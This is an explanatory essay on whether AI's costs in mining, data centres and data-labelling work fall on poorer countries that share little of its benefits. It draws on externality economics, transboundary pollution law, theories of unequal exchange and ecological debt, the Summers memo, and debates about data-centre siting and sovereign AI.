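# Do AI's Costs Fall on Countries That Do Not Share Its Benefits? The Precedent of Exported Environmental Damage

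## What it means to export an environmental cost

A steelworks, a mine or a waste tip can stand in one country and serve buyers in another. Since the 1970s, critics have accused wealthy countries of profiting from this by enjoying the goods while poorer places are left with the air and water pollution. Artificial intelligence has revived the charge. AI systems depend on electricity, cooling water, mined metals and the work of people who label data, and companies buy much of this abroad. Whether AI repeats the older pattern depends partly on the facts and partly on the meaning of "exporting a cost", which economists, lawyers and campaigners define differently.

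### A factory, a border and a cost of 30

Economists speak of an externality when an activity puts a cost on people who neither agreed to it nor receive compensation for it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which someone serving a paying customer also harms outsiders, who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and left townspeople to pay for extra laundry and lighting. Such costs also distort production. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a polluter who considers only its own costs will make more of the product than it would if it counted everyone's.

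Suppose that a factory in country A earns its owners 100 a year, and that its smoke does 30 of damage a year to farms in country B. Nobody compensates the farmers. The two countries together are 70 better off, but all of the gain is in A and all of the loss is in B. A filter that stops the smoke would prevent 30 of damage a year, so for the two countries together it is worth buying if it costs 20 a year but not if it costs 40. If it costs 40, the only remaining question is who should bear the 30 of damage. The owners will not buy the filter at either price if left to themselves.

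Pigou proposed a tax equal to the damage. If the filter costs 20, the owners will buy it to avoid a tax of 30. If it costs 40, they will pay the tax and keep polluting, and the farmers will still lose 30 because the money goes to A's treasury. Pigou could point to the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that cars wore out, but no similar arrangement sends money from A's treasury to B's farmers. A's government also has little reason to levy the tax. Pigou measured success by the "national dividend", roughly the income of one country, and smoke that lands on foreigners does not reduce it.

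The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known challenge to this approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal, because sparing the farmers hurts the factory. The aim should therefore be to avoid the more serious harm. If bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the most valuable outcome whoever held the legal right. He illustrated this with cattle that stray into a neighbour's crops. Suppose adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. A rancher who is liable for damage must pay that $3. A rancher who is not liable can collect up to $3 from the farmer for keeping only two animals, and loses that money by keeping the third. Either way the third steer costs the rancher $3, so the herd ends up the same size.

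In the same way, if the factory is free to pollute, the farmers in B can offer its owners 25 to fit the filter that costs 20, and both sides gain. If the farmers had a right to clean air, the owners would pay for the same filter themselves. Coase made his claim with "questions of equity apart". But arguments about rich and poor countries are mostly about equity, so it matters a good deal that the victims pay for the filter when the factory is free to pollute.

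Under a liability rule, a court orders the owners to compensate the farmers for the damage the smoke does. If the filter costs 20, the owners buy it. If it costs 40, they keep polluting, pay the farmers 30 and still earn 70. For this to work, some court must have power over the owners and be willing to hear claims from foreigners.

| Arrangement | Filter costs 20: owners | Filter costs 20: farmers | Filter costs 40: owners | Filter costs 40: farmers | Filter costs 40: A's treasury |
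|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 100 | −30 | 100 | −30 | 0 |
| Tax of 30 on the smoke | 80 | 0 | 70 | −30 | 30 |
| Bargain, factory free to pollute | 105 | −25 | 100 | −30 | 0 |
| Liability for damage | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The cheap filter gets built under all three remedies. When the filter is too expensive, the total is 70 in every row, and the farmers avoid a loss only under liability.

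### Bargains between governments

Coase recognised that bargaining has costs, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Between states these costs are high, as the history of the Rhine shows. Potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, discharged salt into the river for decades. According to *The Chlorides Convention*, a short history by the Rhine states' joint commission, the ICPR, this pushed chloride at the German-Dutch border above 400 milligrams per litre and caused serious trouble for drinking water and irrigation. Under the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine against Pollution by Chlorides*, which five governments signed in 1976, France was to inject some of the salt underground at a cost of 132 million francs. The Netherlands, which is downstream and had the most salt in its water, agreed to pay the largest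 share, 34 per cent, while France and Germany were to pay 30 per cent each and Switzerland 6 per cent.

Even so, the first cut in discharges took effect only in January 1987, and in 1988 the ministers rejected the larger second cut as too inefficient and too costly. These countries were prosperous neighbours with a standing commission, and poorer countries negotiating with richer ones start from a worse position. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rules for Transboundary Pollution* gives one reason. In its model of bargaining between jurisdictions, politicians are likely to reach an efficient settlement when both sides profit and suffer similarly from pollution, and unlikely to otherwise.

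In *Why Don't States Implement the Polluter Pays Principle?* (Legal Planet, 2019), the environmental-law scholar Jesse Reynolds added that no central authority enforces international law, and that a state can send pollution over a border without its neighbour being able to physically block it. Many governments endorse the idea that the polluter should pay, but Reynolds found that about half of the agreements in force that contain it are purely European, and the rest mention it without making it binding. States have instead accepted a duty to take care, which Reynolds considers fairly efficient. A reader replied under the article that an efficient polluter could still compensate the states it harms. The reply seems right. In the earlier example, where the filter costs 40, the factory should keep running, but that does not justify leaving the farmers with the loss of 30.

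### Four ways for a cost to end up abroad

In the factory example, the smoke itself crosses the border. Most accusations against wealthy countries concern burden-shifting, a broader category that covers any process by which one country's consumption causes environmental damage in another, whether or not pollution crosses the border. Burden-shifting happens through four channels.

Cross-border pollution is the clearest example of an exported environmental cost. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail damaged farms in the American state of Washington. Greenhouse gases are the extreme case, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted. Helbling called them the most pressing and complex externality problem. Because nobody owns the atmosphere and everybody is affected, private bargains between polluters and those they harm are impossible.

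Polluting production can also move abroad. In 1974 the Japanese company Kawasaki Steel began building an iron ore sintering plant on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Sintering, a dirty early stage of steelmaking, bakes fine ore into lumps for blast furnaces, and the plant made these lumps for export. Coase had listed a similar remedy alongside tax and liability, which was to keep the factory out of residential districts. The weakness of this remedy is that someone may live at the new site too.

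Kawasaki's reasons for moving are less clear than critics of the project suggested. Residents near its works at Chiba, on Tokyo Bay, sued the company over pollution in 1975, but construction in Mindanao had already started. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese steel firm expanding on Mindanao* gave a different reason, that the company's Tokyo Bay site was so crowded it could hardly expand there. Both pollution complaints and lack of space may have contributed. The distinction matters because economists reserve the term pollution haven effect for moves caused by stricter rules at home. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) examines one such case, in which a tighter American lead standard in 2009 led to used batteries being sent to Mexican recyclers.

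Mining for export doesn't require an industry to relocate, because the ore is already there. The Mamut copper mine in Malaysian Borneo, a joint venture with a Japanese firm, released large amounts of toxic sludge into nearby rivers. The sludge remained in Malaysia even if the metal was sold abroad.

A country can also export an environmental cost by using a product until it wears out and then sending the waste abroad. In the late 1980s, an Italian businessman shipped about 4,000 tons of toxic waste, labelled as fertiliser, to the Nigerian port of Koko.

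### Permission and the law

Of these channels, only cross-border pollution is transboundary harm in the legal sense, which is damage in one state physically caused by an activity in another. *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, excludes activities that harm only the state in which they take place. The articles also require the damage abroad to follow physically from the nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and not from an intervening policy decision. Smoke blown across a border meets this test. A decision in Tokyo to build a plant in Mindanao does not, because the plant's dust falls on the Philippines. Waste shipped abroad reaches its destination by human choice, and states have had to write separate rules for it.

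The drafters knew about the problem of foreign-owned plants. According to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, they considered the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries feared that the law would hold them responsible for such plants, whose risks they could neither control nor properly assess. One draft from 1989 would have bound a state only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. A later version presumed that the state knew, which did not satisfy the developing countries. The articles of 2001 place the duty of prevention on the state where the activity takes place, and they protect other states. They do not cover people like those in Bhopal, whom the gas reached without crossing a border.

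This rests on the principle that a state governs its own territory. In three of the channels, the government of the host country (where the mine, factory or waste site operates) has usually given its permission, though at Koko false labels undermined that permission. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Philippine authorities were delighted with the sinter plant, a $210 million investment that brought 600 jobs to an area of high unemployment and might one day supply a national steel industry. On this view, the host has made the kind of bargain Coase described, accepting some dust in return for wages and industry, and outsiders who object are telling a poor country what it may sell.

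The argument has weight, but it assumes that the people who agree to a project are also the people it harms. The Philippines was under martial law when Kawasaki built there, and families living downwind had little say. In Helbling's summary, a sound bargain also requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and equal information on both sides. The developing countries that raised Bhopal complained that the foreign company knew more than they did. Government permission makes a project lawful, but it does not show whether the people harmed agreed to it or received anything for it, which are the two tests for an externality.

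### Where AI uses resources

An AI system draws on resources at several stages, often in different countries. Mining supplies copper, gallium, tantalum and other materials for processors and the equipment that powers them. Chip-making, mostly in East Asia, turns silicon into processors and uses a great deal of electricity and very pure water. In data work, paid workers label, check and moderate the material that companies use to train and run AI systems. Its costs, such as poor pay or long exposure to violent images, fall on workers rather than on land or air. But firms buy data work across borders much as they buy ore, and critics usually raise the labour and environmental complaints together.

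Training is the computation by which a model learns from data, and it often takes weeks or months on thousands of processors. Everyday use then requires more computation for every question to a chatbot, so the system consumes resources for as long as people use it. Both take place in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a constant supply of power and, in many designs, water for cooling. Operators typically replace the machines after a few years and must then dispose of equipment that contains both valuable and toxic metals.

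These stages export environmental costs in different ways. Mining extracts materials for export, and old servers can be shipped abroad as waste. A data centre that serves users abroad is a little like the sinter plant, although cheap power or spare land may explain its location better than weak rules do. Its carbon dioxide spreads worldwide, while its use of local river water and its generator exhaust mainly affect people nearby.

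### Four questions for each cost

Whether a cost of AI follows the older pattern depends on whether it is unpaid, whether it falls in another country, whether demand or decisions abroad caused it, and whether the country that bears it shares in the gains.

Payment counts as compensation only if it reaches the people who bear the environmental cost. A mining company may pay royalties to the national government and nothing to the village whose stream it polluted. A data centre may pay its water bill in full and still not cover the full environmental cost if the price does not reflect the scarcity of water.

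Many sound complaints about AI's environmental harm do not concern exported costs, because the harm stays within one country. If an American company runs its models on power from a gas turbine that pollutes the air of an American town, it harms the neighbours without compensating them, but American regulators and courts are responsible for the remedy.

Cause is harder to establish, because the physical link that would satisfy a lawyer is often missing. A useful test is to ask what would have happened without the foreign buyer or the foreign decision. If a data centre in Chile mainly serves Chileans, its water use is a domestic cost, whoever owns it. The case for saying that Chile has imported the cost is much stronger if the centre serves users in North America and would have been built there but for Chile's cheaper land or easier permits. Most sites will fall somewhere in between, with customers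 in several countries and owners who do not disclose who those customers are.

A host country can earn wages, taxes and royalties from a mine or a data centre, and it can also benefit from using AI, through better medical advice, say, or cheaper translation. A country may have either kind of gain without the other. A cobalt exporter may have few people who can afford AI tools, and people in a country with no mines or data centres may use them every day. Every country bears some of the damage from carbon dioxide and nearly every country has some AI users, so for emissions the question can only be how a country's share of the damage compares with its share of the benefits.

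## The case that AI repeats the export of environmental costs

A mine in a poor country can hold every permit, pay its taxes and sell its metal at the world price. An economist looking for an exported cost would ask what damage that price leaves out. Critics who believe that AI repeats the older pattern begin with the price itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. Poorer countries sell minerals and labour cheaply because they bargain from a weak position.
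2. They have therefore not freely accepted the damage and hardship that the work leaves behind.
3. AI adds to demand for the same minerals and labour, and companies buy them through the same trade routes.
4. The profits, and control of the technology, stay with a few countries.

If all four hold, the countries that lead in AI are leaving costs with people who do not share the benefits, and they owe those people something.

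### Why poor countries' exports are cheap

The argument draws on the theory of ecologically unequal exchange, which holds that trade at market prices transfers resources and labour from poorer to richer countries on balance. The theory grew out of an older dispute about labour alone, which *Linking ecological debt and ecologically unequal exchange* (Warlenius, 2016) traces back to David Ricardo. In 1817 Ricardo recognised that a less productive country gives up more hours of work in trade than it receives. He still thought that both sides gained, whereas Karl Marx called the same trade exploitation.

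The economist Arghiri Emmanuel gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 1972. In his account, investors can move money to wherever profits are highest, but most workers cannot move abroad for higher wages. Profits therefore even out between countries while wages stay far apart. Low wages then lead to low export prices, which benefit foreign customers.

Suppose one country exports copper and another exports machines. A unit of either takes ten hours of work, and competition leaves the owner a profit of 20 on each. Copper workers earn 2 an hour, so a unit of copper sells for 40, while machine workers earn 10 an hour, so a machine sells for 120. The copper country must therefore export three units of copper, made with 30 hours of work, to pay for one machine made with 10 hours, even though the trade balances in money.

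Emmanuel denied that the type of goods explained why prices fell for poor countries' exports and rose for rich countries' exports. Sugar, he wrote, is about as manufactured as soap and more so than Scotch whisky. Marxist critics replied that low wages were a result of imperial power, not the original cause.

In the 1980s Stephen Bunker added energy and raw materials to the account, and from 1998 Alf Hornborg developed a version based on physics. *Core tenets of the theory of ecologically unequal exchange* (Oulu, 2016) explains the mechanism. Manufacturing uses up much of the energy and material that goes into a product, but the product sells for more than those inputs did. The manufacturing country can spend the difference on more inputs, while the mining country has to dig faster to pay for its imports and is left with the exhausted land.

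A processor costs more than its silicon because the price also pays for design and skilled work, so the difference is not evidence of injustice. The leading proponents of the theory of ecologically unequal exchange more or less accept this. Hornborg and Martinez-Alier (2016), in *Ecologically unequal exchange and ecological debt*, object to calling resources "underpaid" because the word implies that a correct price exists. Oulu also treats the theory as a claim about material flows that inspires a moral argument but is not itself a moral argument.

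The moral charge therefore depends on showing that poorer countries' weakness explains the prices, and the theory is underdeveloped on this point. Warlenius concedes that the way terms of trade sustain the exchange "remains under-analyzed", but conjectures that mines and farms in poorer countries compete fiercely with one another, while many firms in rich countries face few rivals and can set their prices. Conditions attached to World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans often intensified competition among poor exporters.

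### Why a pollution tax would not satisfy these critics

Economists in Pigou's tradition see little to object to once a tax or compensation covers an externality. One definition of unequal exchange, given by Joan Martinez-Alier in 2002, is close to this view. He described it as poor regions exporting goods at prices that do not include the cost of local damage and the exhaustion of resources. A high enough royalty or pollution tax would correct those prices.

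Oulu argues that such a remedy is not enough, because the money value of damage depends on income and power. The factory in the earlier example did 30 of damage to farms in country B, so a filter costing 40 was not worth buying. But the damage figure depends partly on B's land prices and wages. If the same smoke fell on a richer country, where land and a lost day's work cost more, the damage might come to 60, and the filter would be worth buying. A tax equal to the damage can thus steer polluting industry towards poor places even when every polluter pays in full. Economists can correct for this by giving a dollar lost by a poor person more weight than one lost by a rich person, but an ordinary pollution tax does not do so.

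### Ecological debt

Ecological debt began as a campaign, unlike the theory of unequal exchange, which academics developed. Environmental groups, mainly in Latin America, took up the idea around 1990, when many poorer countries were struggling to repay foreign loans. They argued that these countries were themselves creditors, because the rich world had used their resources for centuries without paying properly. Pope Francis adopted the idea in his 2015 encyclical on the environment.

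Warlenius treats unequal exchange as a yearly flow and ecological debt as the total that builds up from it. Some of the debt is underpayment, which higher prices would have prevented. Some is physical, and researchers can count it in tonnes of ore or hectares of cleared forest. Some comes from damage that no price could have made acceptable, as when oil extraction in the Niger delta destroyed people's livelihoods. Money can repair such damage only symbolically. In later work, Martinez-Alier concluded that the most important way to repay the debt is to stop adding to it.

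Ecological debt also includes overuse of the atmosphere, which can happen without trade. By Warlenius's account, a gas-powered data centre in Virginia adds to what the United States owes even if it serves only Americans. An economist pricing the same emissions would estimate the damage from the next tonne and charge every emitter the same amount. Supporters of ecological debt instead consider how much of the atmosphere each country has already used, so a tonne emitted by the United States carries a different obligation from a tonne emitted by Kenya.

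### The dual footprint

Both ideas are older than the AI boom. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, the economic sociologist Tubaro (2025) draws on research on environmental and labour footprints and on international production chains to make a similar charge. Tubaro argues that a single process shifts both environmental and labour costs abroad. The dual footprint is the industry's total impact on the natural and social surroundings that supply it with minerals for hardware and data work for software.

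AI companies obtain both metals and labelled data through long chains of contractors. The contractors compete on price, which pushes down pay and leaves little money for protecting workers or land. The AI companies do not employ the miners or labellers, so they need not manage them or set their wages. Distance makes the results easy to overlook. A country can be at the bottom of both chains, as Argentina and Madagascar are in Tubaro's two case studies.

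Some of the cost of data work falls on people who are not party to it. A data worker who earns too little to pay rent may live with parents, and one without sick pay may rely on the benefits of another job. Tubaro calls this free-riding on families and local employers. Unlike the worker, the parents and the other employer neither agreed to the work nor received any payment for it, so their share of the cost looks like an externality in the ordinary sense.

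Whether an AI company is passing a cost on to the parents who help support its data workers depends on what the job is compared with. The company is passing on a cost if the alternative is a job that pays a living wage. But if the alternative is no job, it may be relieving the family of a cost, since the parents might otherwise spend more supporting an unemployed graduate. Wage figures don't show which comparison is fair.

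Tubaro proposes the dual footprint as a way to map impacts, without the calculations of footprint accounting, because official statistics do not separate AI or data work from other industries. Two countries that export both minerals and data work are too few to show how often both sets of costs fall on the same place, though they illustrate how it happens. Madagascar's nickel goes largely to Japan and South Korea, while its data work goes mostly to France, so "one process" here means a shared way of buying.

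### What would count against the argument

| Step | Kind of claim | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining power keeps prices low | Empirical | Strong and weak countries get similar terms for the same mineral or task |
| The costs were not freely accepted | Mainly moral | Communities with full information and a real right to refuse accept similar projects on similar terms |
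| AI adds demand through the same trade routes | Empirical | AI accounts for little of the demand, or buys mainly from rich countries |
| Profits and control stay with a few countries | Empirical | Exporters earn a large share of the gains, or move into better-paid stages of the industry |

Lithium could test the claim about prices. Australia mines more of it than Argentina, and Hornborg and Martinez-Alier count Australia among the exceptions that grew rich on raw materials. If mines in the two countries earn the same price for lithium of the same quality, Argentina's weaker bargaining power is not lowering the price. It could still lead to lower royalties or looser environmental conditions, so the complaint about bargaining power could be right even if the theory of prices is wrong.

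The most disputable step is the inference that people in a weak position do not consent. A person with few options who takes a hard job usually prefers it to the alternatives, and banning the job would leave that person worse off. To answer this, critics need to show that a better bargain was possible and that the buyer's power prevented it.

Evidence of demand from AI is stronger for data work than for mining. Tubaro cites a business forecast that the market for collecting and labelling data will grow from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2030. For minerals, she cites a 2024 study which found that one year of a generative AI service required metals and minerals equal to those in 5,659 smartphones. That is tiny beside the billion or more phones sold each year, although it covers only one service.

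As for the gains, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Canada and France have the most data centres, according to Tubaro's figures. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) also concludes that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few resource-rich actors collect the benefits. But this narrative review of mostly English-language work compares communities and companies more than countries, so harm to a poor neighbourhood beside an American data centre would also fit its conclusion.

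China does not fit the argument well. It sold cheap labour to the world for decades, and Tubaro now lists it with the United States as a leader in AI. So unequal exchange, if it exists, does not stop all poor countries from advancing.

### Human rights and the charge of colonialism

A human-rights version of the case relies less on prices. Regilme (2025), in *Artificial intelligence colonialism*, argues that AI concentrates wealth in an elite, mainly in the Global North (the world's richer countries), while the Global South (the poorer ones) suffers dehumanising work and damaged ecosystems, and treats these harms as human-rights abuses. A liability rule lets a factory keep polluting as long as it pays for the damage, but a right is supposed to give stronger protection, so a rise in national income does not excuse forced labour at a mine.

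The approach works best where coercion is clear. OpenGlobalRights' *The artificial intelligence dilemma for peacebuilders and human rights defenders* describes armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo that finance themselves by controlling access to minerals such as cobalt and copper. One can doubt that local people agreed to this without relying on a theory of trade. The approach is harder to apply to data work. Tubaro knows of no evidence of forced labour there, so the complaint has to rest on low pay and poor protection.

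Regilme's word "colonialism" has become common. According to The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, a 2018 article on "data colonialism" by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias has more than 2,000 citations. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) introduced a series on parallels between AI and the colonial past. The article concedes that the industry does not seize land as the conquistadors did or rely on mass slavery, but claims that AI companies have found new ways to exploit cheap and insecure labour.

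It is unclear what the word "colonialism" explains that unequal bargaining power does not. Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023) mentions data workers in low-income countries who earn as little as $10 a day, and prison inmates in Finland who were offered such work for less than $2 an hour. The prisoners have very little bargaining power, but not because of empire. In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global* (2017), Casilli objected that parallels with slavery and colonisation miss what is historically new about today's inequalities. He preferred "coloniality", a term for patterns of exclusion and exploitation that can occur in Western countries too.

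Defenders of the colonial comparison reply that colonial history shaped today's bargaining power. *Decolonial AI* (2020) argues that accounts of power in AI are incomplete if they ignore colonial continuities. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) adds that the comparison helps people see the harms as structural injustices, which don't end when one bad employer leaves. The reply is partly right, because wages alone don't determine where French firms buy data work. The language and institutions that France left in Madagascar help explain why they buy it there. But Venezuela became a source of data workers because its economy collapsed, and South Korea, itself a former colony, buys nickel from Madagascar.

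History may matter more to what is owed. A buyer might owe fairer terms to a seller it finds in a weak position, but a country that helped to create that weakness might also owe repair for the past. Yet the reforms these writers propose mostly concern present terms. *AI Colonialism* (2025), a conference abstract, calls for international labour standards, transparent supply chains and sustainable practices. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (2024), Chinmayi Arun argues that regulators may need to coordinate globally as well as act locally. Someone who blamed only unequal bargaining power, rather than history, could support all of these proposals.

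## The case that costs stay near the benefits, and the case that exclusion is the greater loss

A trade economist might ask why sales of minerals or data work need reform if both sides agreed to them. The usual defence of trade between rich and poor countries is comparative advantage, the principle that a country should export the goods it can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Even a country that is worse than its trading partners at making everything can gain this way.

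Suppose a unit of electricity in a rich country can run 10 computing tasks or make 10 tonnes of aluminium. In a poorer, hotter country it can run 6 tasks or make 2 tonnes. The poorer country is worse at both, but it gives up only a third of a tonne of aluminium for each task, while the rich country gives up a whole tonne. If the poorer country moves one unit of electricity from aluminium to computing, it gains 6 tasks and loses 2 tonnes. If the rich country moves half a unit from computing to aluminium, it loses 5 tasks and gains 5 tonnes. Together they now run one more task and make 3 more tonnes.

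Trade increases total output, but the price determines how the countries divide it. The rich country could keep nearly all of the extra output while the poorer one still gained a little, so comparative advantage and unequal exchange can both be true. The example also leaves out any damage not included in the price of electricity, such as a drained river.

Economists who defend trade in this way add that host governments accept mines and data centres for good reasons, mainly jobs and revenue. In September 2024 Malaysia introduced a scheme that lets data-centre developers buy clean power directly from producers. Google and Oracle then announced investments there. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) estimates that these investments will contribute more than $9.5 billion to the Malaysian economy by 2030.

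### The memo that Lawrence Summers signed

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that applied this reasoning to pollution. The leaked extract, known as *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), argues for encouraging dirty industries to move to poor countries and calls the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable".

The argument has three parts. Illness and early death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low. The first units of pollution do little damage, so moving some from Los Angeles to a thinly populated African country would reduce the total harm. And demand for a clean environment rises with income, partly because a tiny increase in the risk of prostate cancer worries people less where many children die before age five.

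Only the point about wages depends on valuing people's health by their earnings, so the point about clean air would hold even if every life counted the same. If damage equals the square of pollution, a city with 10 units suffers 100 and a clean region with 1 unit suffers 1. Moving one unit from the city to the region lowers the city's damage to 81 and raises the region's to 4, which cuts the total from 101 to 85. But the region is worse off by 3, so it has no reason to agree unless somebody pays it.

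Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that Lant Pritchett, a younger economist, wrote the memo as a critique of a draft World Bank report. He said that the passage was an ironic aside and that someone later stripped away its context. Summers told the Senate Finance Committee, in *Nomination of Lawrence H. Summers* (1993), that the memo used inflammatory language to clarify "the strict economic logic" and recommended no policy. Neither man stood by the proposal, but its reasoning has had serious defenders and deserves an answer whether or not Pritchett was joking.

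Hausman and McPherson (2007), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Mainstream Normative Economics*, reconstruct the argument and add compensation to it. In the earlier example, the same smoke did 60 of damage in a rich country and 30 in country B. If the smoke moves to B and the rich country pays B 45, each side is 15 better off. If the rich country pays nothing, B loses 30, but the two countries together have a net gain of 30. *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (2006), by the same two authors, explains that mutual benefit cannot justify a transfer without compensation, but a standard cost-benefit analysis would still favour it. A defender of the memo therefore has to show that the jobs and revenue from a dirty industry are worth at least as much to the host as the damage.

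### What poor people would accept

Hausman and McPherson share Oulu's objection that such calculations put a lower value on the same harm when it falls on poorer people. They add that sending money to poor countries might do more good than sending them pollution.

In *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, Johnson replies that critics wrongly assume poor people see the risks as rich people do. Someone close to starving may sensibly take a better-paid job that endangers their health. Johnson points out that malnutrition, unsafe water and poor sanitation were the leading causes of death in developing countries, and that higher incomes can reduce all three.

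This is the best argument for the memo, but Johnson weakens it by claiming that deaths from pollution in those countries are almost non-existent. Greenstone and Jack (2013), in *Envirodevonomics*, describe substantial costs to health and productivity from poor environmental quality in many developing countries. They are puzzled that affected households seem willing to pay so little for improvements. Poverty may explain this, but people may also not know how the pollution affects them, or may doubt that their money would clean it up.

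Low figures also deserve distrust because a host that accepts new pollution is selling clean air, so the relevant amount is what its people would demand to give it up, not what they could afford to pay for it. In *Why Is Cost-Benefit Analysis So Controversial?*, the economist Robert Frank reports a survey in which students imagined a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The median answers were about $800 when students were asked what they would pay to remove the risk, and about $100,000 when asked what they would have to be paid to accept it. The answers were hypothetical, but surveys on environmental questions show similar gaps.

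Frank still defends cost-benefit analysis that doesn't adjust for income, using the example of a radio station. One rich listener would pay $1,000 to change its format, and two poor listeners would pay $100 each to prevent the change. A vote would block it, at a net loss of $800. If the format changes, but the rich listener pays an extra $500 in tax and the two poor listeners each pay $250 less, all three come out ahead. Critics answer that poor people lack the power to secure such a deal. Frank replies that anyone with enough power to block a policy also has enough power to demand payment for accepting it.

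The reply is convincing inside a democracy with a working tax system. It is much weaker between countries, because the US government doesn't cut taxes for villagers who live beside a foreign mine, and people who could not have blocked the mine have nothing to bargain with.

### Who agrees and who enforces

A government may accept pollution on behalf of people who have little say, as with the sinter plant in Mindanao. A defender of such decisions can reply that every government approves roads and power stations that some residents oppose. Rich countries industrialised this way, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would stop poor countries from doing the same.

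Where residents are free to protest, they can sometimes improve the terms of a project. The Tony Blair Institute describes a planned data centre in Uruguay that would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. After public protests, a new design cut water use by 95 per cent, though it needed more electricity. Local consent does not protect people in other countries who are harmed by the project's carbon dioxide, since their governments had no say in the permit.

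Many governments also struggle to enforce the terms they agree to. Boyce (2004) describes trade at prices that omit external costs as "the globalization of market failure", and blames governments as well as markets, since officials may be unable to correct the prices. Hausman and McPherson add that moving industry to countries with weaker enforcement could increase total pollution. They set this objection aside because it does not challenge the memo's method, but an increase in pollution can reverse the memo's result. If the smoke doubles when the factory moves to B, the damage there rises from 30 to at least 60, and the gain disappears. Levinson (2023) found in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?* that similar industries pollute more per unit of output in poorer countries.

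Economists who favour trade would strengthen the host's regulators, perhaps with revenue from the investment, and let the trade continue. This is sensible, but competition between hosts works against it. The Tony Blair Institute reports that countries already offer tax breaks and looser environmental requirements to attract data centres, which reduces both the revenue and the protection.

### Where companies build data centres

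The memo calls it "lamentable" that so much pollution comes from industries such as electricity generation, whose output people have to use nearby. AI partly removes this obstacle to moving pollution abroad, because a data centre can answer questions from users in one country while the power station that supplies it pollutes another. A company that followed the memo would run its models on the dirtiest power in the countries with the lowest wages.

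Companies have mostly not done so. The United States and China together host nearly half of the world's cloud regions with AI chips (areas where companies rent out computing power), according to the Tony Blair Institute. Africa, the Middle East and Latin America combined receive less than 4 per cent of new data-centre capacity, a figure that Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. One likely reason is that data centres need very reliable electricity, which many poor countries lack.

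Much of the local cost of running AI therefore falls on countries that also earn large profits from it. The institute quotes a forecast that data centres will use 11 to 12 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 3 to 4 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that costs stay near the benefits, but it covers only the operation of data centres, not the mines that supply them or the people who label the data.

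### The cost of having no AI computing

Many people who work on development see the same figures as the problem. A country with no data centres escapes their noise, exhaust and demand for water, but it may also miss out on the technology. The Tony Blair Institute describes much of the poorer world as "compute deserts", where businesses and researchers can rent little or no AI computing locally. It argues that this holds back local invention and skills, and makes AI harder to govern. On this view, being left out is a greater risk to poor countries than the pollution, so they should try to attract data centres.

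The institute suggests that Chad, Sudan and other countries with weak power grids share computing with their neighbours and put basic electricity and internet access first. It says countries such as Chile and Egypt, which have better power supplies but small AI industries, should seek data centres on strict terms. India, Brazil and Malaysia, where AI is growing faster than the grid, should also invest in newer kinds of clean power.

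The terms matter because the institute accepts much of the critics' case. Most of the value of a data centre comes from the AI applications it runs, and the income usually goes to the places where people use those applications. Data centres need few staff, and the power stations built for them often supply nobody else. The institute fears that in countries like Chile they could become "an extractive sector". It proposes that contracts require investment in new renewable power or the grid, local training, published figures on energy and water use, and a share of the computing capacity for local start-ups and universities. Poorer countries would agree on these terms together, so that companies could not play them off against each other.

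Governments would find it hard to maintain a joint position. Any one of them might win the whole project by offering slightly easier terms than its neighbours, and each knows the others face the same temptation.

It is also unclear how much a country gains by hosting data centres, since a nurse in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia. Grigorian, in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industries but can help businesses adopt AI by improving governance. If Grigorian is right, exclusion from AI is a serious loss, but a data centre is often a poor remedy for it. Supporters of local computing reply that a country which relies on foreign providers also depends on their prices and their willingness to continue the service.

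### Sovereign AI

Governments worried about this dependence have pursued "sovereign AI", systems that a country can govern under its own laws and run with some independence from foreign suppliers. Syed and colleagues count more than $200 billion of state-led commitments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026. India has deployed 34,381 AI chips through 14 cloud providers, and 49 African countries have endorsed a declaration and a $60 billion AI fund. However, the $200 billion total consists of announcements, and it includes commitments by the United Arab Emirates, a rich country that plans one of the world's largest data-centre sites with OpenAI and other American companies.

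Keeping data and computing in Africa has clear political appeal. At a meeting in Tangier in April 2026, African policymakers called for data to stay in Africa and under African control (allAfrica, *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence*, 2026). Ndege (2026) reported in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* that AI was also prominent when African leaders met in Nairobi the following month. The Tony Blair Institute also wants more local computing, but warns that strict rules on keeping data in the country would hamper local businesses and make it harder for neighbouring countries to share machines.

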